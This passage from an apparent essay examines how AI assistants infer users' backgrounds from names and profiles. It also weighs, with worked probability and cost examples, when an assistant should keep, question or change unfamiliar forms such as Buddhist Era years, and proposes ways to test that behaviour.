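The first row shows that the choice of name list didn't matter. Black names and white names also changed the answers in almost identical ways, again with a correlation of about 0.99. Most of the change seems to have come from having any name in the prompt. An experimenter who compared a Black name with no name could easily mistake that change for an effect of race.

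Conclusions about bias also depended on the cue. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested that Black users got more favourable answers, and others suggested the opposite.

An experiment that uses only names should compare names with one another, because adding any name at all might change a model's answers, and it should draw conclusions only about names. The effect of adding a name is probably less of a problem for Pawar and colleagues, because they counted suggestions from one particular culture, and there is no obvious reason why just any name would produce more Korean food. But we still can't use their results to predict what a model would assume if Takahiro mentioned his grandparents in Osaka or wrote English with Portuguese turns of phrase.

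In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six persona cues across seven models. The cues were highly correlated overall, but the responses varied enough for the choice of cue to change findings about bias.

Explicitly stating a user's background may even bring out more stereotypes than giving a name that suggests it. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, asked five open models to write self-descriptions as members of different groups. The results were less stereotyped when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" than when it used a label such as "a Hispanic woman". Writing as someone is a different task from helping them, so the finding may not apply to ordinary assistants.

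### Matching the group at the expense of the person

A fuller profile might seem to solve the problem, since it gives the assistant more to go on than a name. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested this with the profiles and answers of 1,000 people who had taken part in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions in three conditions:

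1. The model knew nothing about the person.
2. It had a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.
3. Instead of the profile, it had a simulated conversation about careers or investments, based on the same person.

The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. They also measured what they call homogenisation, by checking whether the model's answers were closer than the person's to the typical answers of the person's demographic group:

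distance(model, group) < distance(person, group)

For example, if a group typically answers 7 on a ten-point scale and one member answers 2, a model that answers 6 for that member is closer to the group than the member is. The actual measure combines all 55 questions. Another group member in the model's place would be closer to the group than the first member about half the time, so the human baseline is 50%.

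| Model | Accuracy, nothing known | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career conversation | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
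| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, but those five also pulled 55% to 83% of people towards their group. To check whether this was chance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. For all five models, the real labels gave a significantly higher rate than shuffled labels on all six attributes. Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate with a profile and still pulled 69% of people towards their group, so the pull can occur without a gain in accuracy.

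Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but some of it is unavoidable. If the only information a model has about someone is their group, the group's typical answer is usually a sensible guess, and a model that always gave it would have a homogenisation rate of almost 100%. A profile doesn't show how a person differs from others with the same profile. The harm comes when an assistant treats the guess as a fact about the user.

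Conversations reduced homogenisation in every model, which the researchers see as promising. But as the answers moved away from the group, they did not necessarily match the individual better. GPT-5.1 was less accurate with a career conversation (0.539) than with no information about the person (0.584).

The study covered values, which vary much more within a group than conventions for writing dates do. An assistant that knows Takahiro lives in Brazil can reasonably expect him to write the day before the month, because almost everyone there does. Living in Brazil is a poor reason to assume that he is Catholic or eats beef, because many Brazilians are not Catholic and many do not eat beef.

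### Which evidence justifies which assumption?

An assistant may have several kinds of evidence about Takahiro. The table ranks them roughly by how much they reveal about how he writes dates. The ranking is based more on reasoning about each cue than on experiments.

| Evidence | Example | What it justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | "Please put the day first" | following it | anything he did not mention |
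| His own format | he has already written 25/12/2025 | reading 03/04/2026 as 3 April | his religion, diet and nationality |
| Account locale | region set to Brazil | starting with metric units, reais and day-first dates | whether he chose the setting or still lives there |
| Language | he writes in English | replying in English | his country and date format |
| Name | Takahiro Mori | treating Mori as the surname | nearly everything else |

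A user's explicit statement takes priority over other evidence only for what it covers. If Takahiro says he is Brazilian but writes 12/25/2025, he is putting the month first, perhaps because he works for an American company. That date is a better guide to how he will write the next one than his nationality is.

A user's own format is good evidence because it shows his conventions directly, so the assistant doesn't have to guess which group he belongs to and what members of that group do. The assistant needs an unambiguous example, such as 25/12/2025 rather than 05/06/2025. It should also check that the user wrote the example himself, since a date in a contract he pasted in may follow someone else's convention.

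Account locale, the region and language setting on an account or device, is less direct evidence of a user's conventions. People may keep the setting their device came with, or move abroad without changing it. Some languages are more useful cues than others. English is an official or everyday language in many countries with different conventions, while Portuguese would narrow the choice considerably. Miao and colleagues suggest that models may also confuse indirect cues to Brazil with cues to other Latin American countries.

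These formats are weak evidence of a user's religion or diet. A cue is evidence of a trait only if it is more common among people with the trait than among people without it. Catholics, Buddhists, Muslims and atheists in São Paulo all write the day first, so a day-first date from a user there doesn't help an assistant infer the user's religion.

A date format that looks religious may not indicate the user's religion. Thai Muslims and Christians also write Buddhist Era years, because that is the country's official calendar. A Filipino Catholic who works in Riyadh may need to enter a Hijri date from a residence permit. The assistant should read the date as Hijri, but it has no reason to suggest a halal restaurant or ask about Ramadan.

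## When should an assistant keep, question or change an unfamiliar form?

Knowing where a user lives makes one reading of a form more likely, but the assistant still has to decide whether to keep, question or change the form. That decision depends on how likely the form is to be a mistake, and on how much harm it would do to change a correct form or keep a mistaken one.

Suppose an assistant is checking this year's customer records and finds one with the year 2569. The customer may have mistyped the year or used the Buddhist Era, in which 2026 is 2569. The figures in the calculations below are invented.

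### How likely is a mistake?

At a company with customers in many countries, one record in 10,000 contains 2569 as a typing mistake, and one in 100,000 contains it as a Buddhist Era year. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a mistake is the share of records with 2569 by mistake, divided by the share with 2569 for any reason:

P(mistake | 2569) = 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.91

A million records would then contain 100 mistakes and 10 valid years, so the assistant would be right to suspect a mistake in about 91% of these cases.

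In a Thai office, people make the same typing mistake just as often, but 30% of records use the Buddhist Era:

P(mistake | 2569) = 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.3) ≈ 0.0003

Out of 10,000 records, 3,000 now have a valid 2569 and one has it by mistake, so the chance that any given 2569 is a mistake is about 0.03%. An assistant that still changed every 2569, as it did at the first company, would change 3,000 correct years to fix one wrong one.

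The company's 91% also depends on the assumption that one record in 10,000 contains 2569 by mistake. That rate is high, because turning 2026 into 2569 takes three wrong digits. If one record in 10,000 instead contained one of a hundred impossible years, all equally likely, only one in a million would have 2569 by mistake, and the chance that a 2569 was a mistake would fall from 91% to 9%. A typist is unlikely to enter a year exactly 543 ahead of the present one by accident, but that is the year a Thai customer would write. An assistant should therefore consider how a slip could have produced the form, as well as how rare the form is.

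Other details in the record can matter even more. A 91% chance of a mistake means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose half of the customers who use the Buddhist Era give a Thai phone number, and one in a thousand of those who mistyped the year do. If this record has a Thai number, the assistant should multiply the odds by 0.001 ÷ 0.5, which gives 0.02 to 1, or about a 2% chance of a mistake.

An assistant doesn't know these rates exactly. Its training gives it some sense of how common a form is in text overall, but that may be a poor guide to how common the form is in either office. The other records in the same column are usually better evidence.

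### What does each mistake cost?

Let p be the chance that the form is a mistake, W the cost of changing a form that was right, and M the cost of a missed error. Keeping the form costs pM on average, because it does harm only if the form was wrong. Changing it costs (1 − p)W, because it does harm only if the form was right. Changing is therefore better than keeping when

(1 − p)W < pM, or p > W ÷ (W + M)

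If a wrong change and a missed error do equal harm, the assistant should change any form that is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong change does five times as much harm, the assistant should change a form only when the chance that it is wrong is above five-sixths, or about 83%. A wrong change will often do more harm, because a fluent replacement is harder to notice than a mistake left in place.

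The assistant can also ask. If the user knows the answer, the only harm from asking is the time and annoyance of replying, and asking is the best choice when that harm is less than both (1 − p)W and pM. Suppose a missed error wastes 10 minutes of somebody's time, a wrong change wastes 50, and a question takes one minute to answer.

| | Keep | Change | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| International company (p = 91%) | 9.1 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 1 minute |
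| Thai office (p = 0.03%) | 0.003 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 minute |

At the company, asking is the best choice, and changing the year is better than keeping it. In the Thai office, asking loses about 300 times as much time as leaving the year alone. Given these times, asking is best whenever the chance of a mistake is between 10% and 98%. That range shrinks as questions take longer, and it disappears once a question takes more than about eight minutes.

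The formula for changing a form works only if the assistant knows what to put in its place. A customer who typed 2569 by mistake might have meant 2026, 2069 or 1969. If the assistant's repair would be right only one time in three, and a wrong repair does as much harm as a missed error, the threshold rises from 83% to 94%. At the company, a 91% chance of a mistake would then be too low to justify a change, even if the assistant couldn't ask.

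### When the costs change

The easier a change is to undo, the less harm a wrong one does. If the assistant marks its edits and keeps the original beside them, W may fall to about the same as M, which would lower the threshold to about 50%. The threshold rises again if the assistant is about to submit a visa application or issue an airline ticket.

Legal documents justify a much higher threshold for making changes. If a wrong change to a lease does 99 times as much harm as a missed error, the assistant needs to be more than 99% sure before changing anything. If a signed contract contains a real error, the assistant should point it out rather than silently correct it, since the parties may have to agree on an amendment.

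Keeping a wrong form and changing a correct one can both do serious harm, as with an ambiguous dose such as "1.500 mg". The threshold for changing the form depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so it stays the same if both become a hundred times larger, but asking becomes more valuable. If either mistake wasted 1,000 minutes and a question took one, asking would be best whenever the chance that the form is wrong is between 0.1% and 99.9%.

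An agent, an assistant that carries out a long task largely on its own, may have nobody to ask. If it is cleaning a customer list overnight, a question could stop the work until morning. A wrong change can also spread, because the agent may use the altered year to calculate ages, send reminders or delete expired accounts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, recommends precautions for actions that are hard to undo, including backups, trial runs and a record of how to reverse each step. For the customer list, the agent could keep the original column, put its Gregorian years in a new one and list the doubtful entries for someone to check in the morning.

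Repeated questions waste people's time and can make them careless. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. If an assistant asked about every Buddhist Era year in 10,000 Thai records, answering at a minute each would take days, and nobody would still be reading carefully by the end. Asking once which calendar the column uses would take one minute. Similarly, a person with an unusual name should not have to defend it in every conversation.

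### Many odd entries really are slips

Some programmers respond to lists like McKenzie's by pointing out that most strange entries don't come from neglected conventions. Some aren't attempts to give a name, such as insults aimed at the company or code meant to damage its database. A field that accepted every possible name would have to accept any string of characters, even an empty one, so it would also accept every mistake.

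The purpose of the database also matters. A delivery company needs to get parcels to the right people, not to represent every naming system in the world. If it never questions an address, some customers will not receive their parcels. Accepting everything therefore also harms users, perhaps most of all people entering details in a second language or on a small screen.

The international company's numbers support this objection. A million records contain 110 instances of 2569, of which 100 are mistakes. Keeping every instance as typed wastes the most time, at 1,000 minutes. Changing them all wastes 500 minutes, and asking about them all takes 110.

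But this only justifies checking entries at that company. In the Thai office, changing every 2569 would waste 2,500 hours to save ten minutes. The totals also leave out who is harmed. The 100 mistakes could belong to any customer, while the ten false corrections all affect people who use the Buddhist Era, who will probably have the same trouble at their bank. A designer could treat repeated harm to one group as more serious than scattered harm and raise W. How much to raise it is a question of fairness that can't be settled with the formula.

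One reply is that an assistant can avoid the choice by showing a visible flag, which keeps the form and still warns the user about a possible slip. This is often better than silence, but it isn't free. Let F be the time it takes to read a flag, and d the chance that a user who reads it catches a real mistake:

average cost of a flag = F + p(1 − d)M

Suppose a flag takes 12 seconds to read and leads the user to catch 70% of real mistakes. At the international company, flagging the year loses 2.9 minutes on average, which is less than keeping or changing it but more than asking a question that the user has to answer. In the Thai office, the flag would be worth showing only if people could read it in about a seventh of a second. There, 3,000 of every 3,001 flags would be false corrections, so people would soon stop reading them, and d, the share of real mistakes caught, would fall towards zero.

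In some tasks, the assistant also shouldn't put a flag in the output itself. If another program reads the output, a comment in the date field may cause an error. If the output is a letter, the recipient would see the flag, so the assistant has to put it in the chat instead.

Careful wording can make a query less of a burden on the user. "Please check this date" suggests that the user is wrong. "I've read 2569 as the Thai year for 2026" shows how the assistant understood the date and doesn't require an answer. A user who had mistyped the year would still be surprised to see Thailand mentioned, and so could catch the mistake. A note like this is most useful when the assistant has used the date, for example to count the days until the handover.

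### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the rule most relevant to unfamiliar forms covers requests to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it. Under this rule, the assistant should change only what the user asked it to change. In a conversation, it may point out that something else needs correcting. If a program will read the output, the assistant should follow the instructions without comment.

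OpenAI illustrates this with code that is supposed to find the smallest number in a list but starts its search from zero, so it gives the wrong answer when every number is positive. The user only wants to add labels for the types of data. The assistant should add the labels and leave the probable bug alone. It should mention the bug in a conversation, but not when only a program will read the result.

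By the same reasoning, an assistant that translates the letter about the land should keep 2569 even if it suspects a mistake, and raise its doubts in the chat. But it can't visibly flag them this way in automated settings where nobody may look at the result.

The rule helps less when the user asks the assistant to fix any mistakes, because it doesn't settle whether 2569 is one. Under another part of the document, the assistant should consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its literal wording, and take special care if the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not" or giving contradictory details. In that case, the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences.

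A Thai lease may give the year as 2569, counted in the Buddhist calendar, and say that the handover is next month. These dates are consistent, but a model that assumes the Gregorian calendar will find a contradiction of more than five centuries. The rule about mistakes therefore works only if the model already recognises the convention.

OpenAI's guidance on unstated assumptions is close to the calculation above. The assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and look for the answer in the context before it asks. If the question would be trivial, it should state its assumption and let the user correct it. Asked about colleges in Rochester, for example, it should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant another Rochester. The guidance doesn't quantify the harm or the inconvenience, and could hardly do so for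 every setting.

OpenAI says the assistant should generally assume that people have goals and preferences like those of an "average, reasonable human being", so that it doesn't ask needless questions. This default is sensible when the user wants a recipe or a summary, but it could work against users with less common conventions. A model that extended it to calendars would read most years as Gregorian. OpenAI limits the risk by adding that the default must never override a user's explicit or implicit instructions. A Buddhist Era year in the user's own text could count as an implicit instruction, but the model has to recognise it as one.

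The guidance on culture mainly concerns how an assistant describes traditions, which it should do with proper context and respect for the group. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains its role and mentions criticism of some rulings, while a bad one recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts. An assistant could follow this advice when describing the Thai calendar and still mistake a Thai date for an error and change it.

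These rules also differ in strength. The rule against unrequested changes is a default that a user or developer must override explicitly, while the advice about assumptions and questions is a guideline that context can override. The stricter rule protects unfamiliar forms, because a model shouldn't treat a request to make a letter more professional as permission to change the calendar used for its dates.

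According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company has since revised the document, with an update on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This might also affect unfamiliar forms, because a model that doesn't recognise the Buddhist Era could treat a handover in 2569 as a false premise.

Models don't always follow the rules their companies write for them. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These rates cover many kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how often the models leave an unfamiliar date alone.

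Anthropic relies more on general principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its assistant, Claude, and Anthropic uses the document in training. The company argues that a model needs to understand the reasons for its behaviour to use good judgment in new situations. It accepts that specific rules are more predictable and easier to test, and keeps some for especially high-stakes behaviour, but worries that a model may apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated.

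A rule never to change a year would be easy to test and would protect the Thai lease, but it would also leave obvious typing mistakes in place after a user had asked for corrections. A model with good judgment could distinguish those mistakes from correct but unfamiliar years. However, it can't work out from general principles that 30% of an office's records use the Buddhist Era. It has to get that from the records or the user.

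### How to test the behaviour directly

A direct test needs both valid forms and real errors, placed in otherwise identical documents. An assistant that never corrected anything would get a perfect score on a test with only valid forms, and flagging everything would be the best strategy on a test with only errors. The table gives some possible pairs.

| Valid form | Real slip |
|---|---|
| A Thai lease runs from 2566 to 2569 | The lease runs from 2566 to 2509 |
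| 3 rai (4,800 square metres) | 3 rai (480 square metres) |
| Sutrisno is the name in both the letter and the signature | The letter names "Sutrsino", but the signature is "Sutrisno" |
| 12,34,567 rupees (about 12.3 lakh) | 12,34,567 rupees (about 123 lakh) |
| Iftar is at 6.30 pm | Iftar is at 6.30 am |

Each slip contradicts something else in its document, so a careful reader can find it without knowing what the writer intended. A second set of pairs should keep the form the same and change the document around it. For example, the year 2569 would appear in a Thai lease and in a British plumber's invoice where every other date is in 2026. A model couldn't do well on these pairs just by memorising a list of acceptable forms.

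*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that covers grammar in several languages, already uses part of this design. Its contributors write sentences with a grammatical error that models fail to detect. If a model reports an error but may have misidentified it, the contributor corrects the sentence and tests the model again. If the model still reports an error, it has made a false correction, and the contributor can submit the corrected sentence as a separate test item.

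That method would work equally well for dates and names. But *M-GATE* includes a sentence with an error only if at least two models miss the error. Leaving out the easy sentences helps expose weaknesses but makes the collection a poor basis for estimating how often they matter. A test of everyday behaviour should use real leases, invoices and letters, chosen before anyone has seen how the models respond.

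Matched pairs are also easy to get wrong. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) compares how models handle names in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi. In an earlier version of its data, some pairs contained two different names for the same person instead of two spellings of one name. The researchers had taken the names from Wikidata, which lists a person's alternative names separately for each language without matching them across languages.

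In all ten examples the researchers list, the name in Latin letters was the more familiar one, so the mistake would have exaggerated the difference they were looking for. They rebuilt the pairs, checked each by hand, and removed Devanagari names that copied the Latin spelling letter by letter and were not how a Marathi writer would give the name. A test of false correction would need the same kind of check by people who use each convention, because a form made up as a "valid" example could be a real error.

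Those people should also decide which responses are acceptable. *JuICE* instructs its model judges to infer the relevant culture from the user's request and to judge each sentence from that culture's perspective. This is a sensible rule for human markers too, but they should be told where a document comes from instead of having to guess. A program can do much of the remaining work, because it only has to check whether "2569" is still there. People would need to read the assistant's comments and decide whether a question was neutral or implied a mistake.

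The test should report at least three results:

- *False corrections:* the share of valid forms that the assistant changed or flagged, with changes and flags counted separately.
- *Missed errors:* the share of real slips that it left without comment.
- *Disclosure:* the share of its changes that it reported. "I standardised the dates" shouldn't count, because the user can't tell from it that 2569 became 2026.

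Accurate conversions that nobody requested should count as false corrections, but they should be counted separately from changes that alter the value, such as changing three rai to three acres.

A single combined score would hide the effect of the setting. Suppose assistant A changes 30% of valid forms and misses 10% of real errors, while assistant B changes 5% and misses 40%. Assume again that a wrong change does five times as much harm as a missed error. The table gives the total harm for 1,000 documents, with one missed error as the unit.

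| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 valid forms, 100 slips | 1,360 | 265 |
| 100 valid forms, 900 slips | 240 | 385 |

Assistant B is much better where most odd forms are valid, and assistant A is better where most are mistakes. A company could use the two separate rates to work out which assistant suits its records.

The test would also have to vary the task. For each document, it could separately ask the assistant to copy the text, make an unrelated edit, translate it, and fix any mistakes. It should also vary whether someone is available to answer the assistant's questions, and count how many the assistant asks when someone is.

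A test needs many documents because false corrections may be rare. If an assistant changes 1% of valid forms, a test with 100 of them has about a 37% chance of finding no changes. With about 300, the chance of finding at least one is 95%. Researchers should also repeat each document several times and include a version with a familiar form, such as 1 March 2026, to separate random copying mistakes from a consistent drift towards the Gregorian year.
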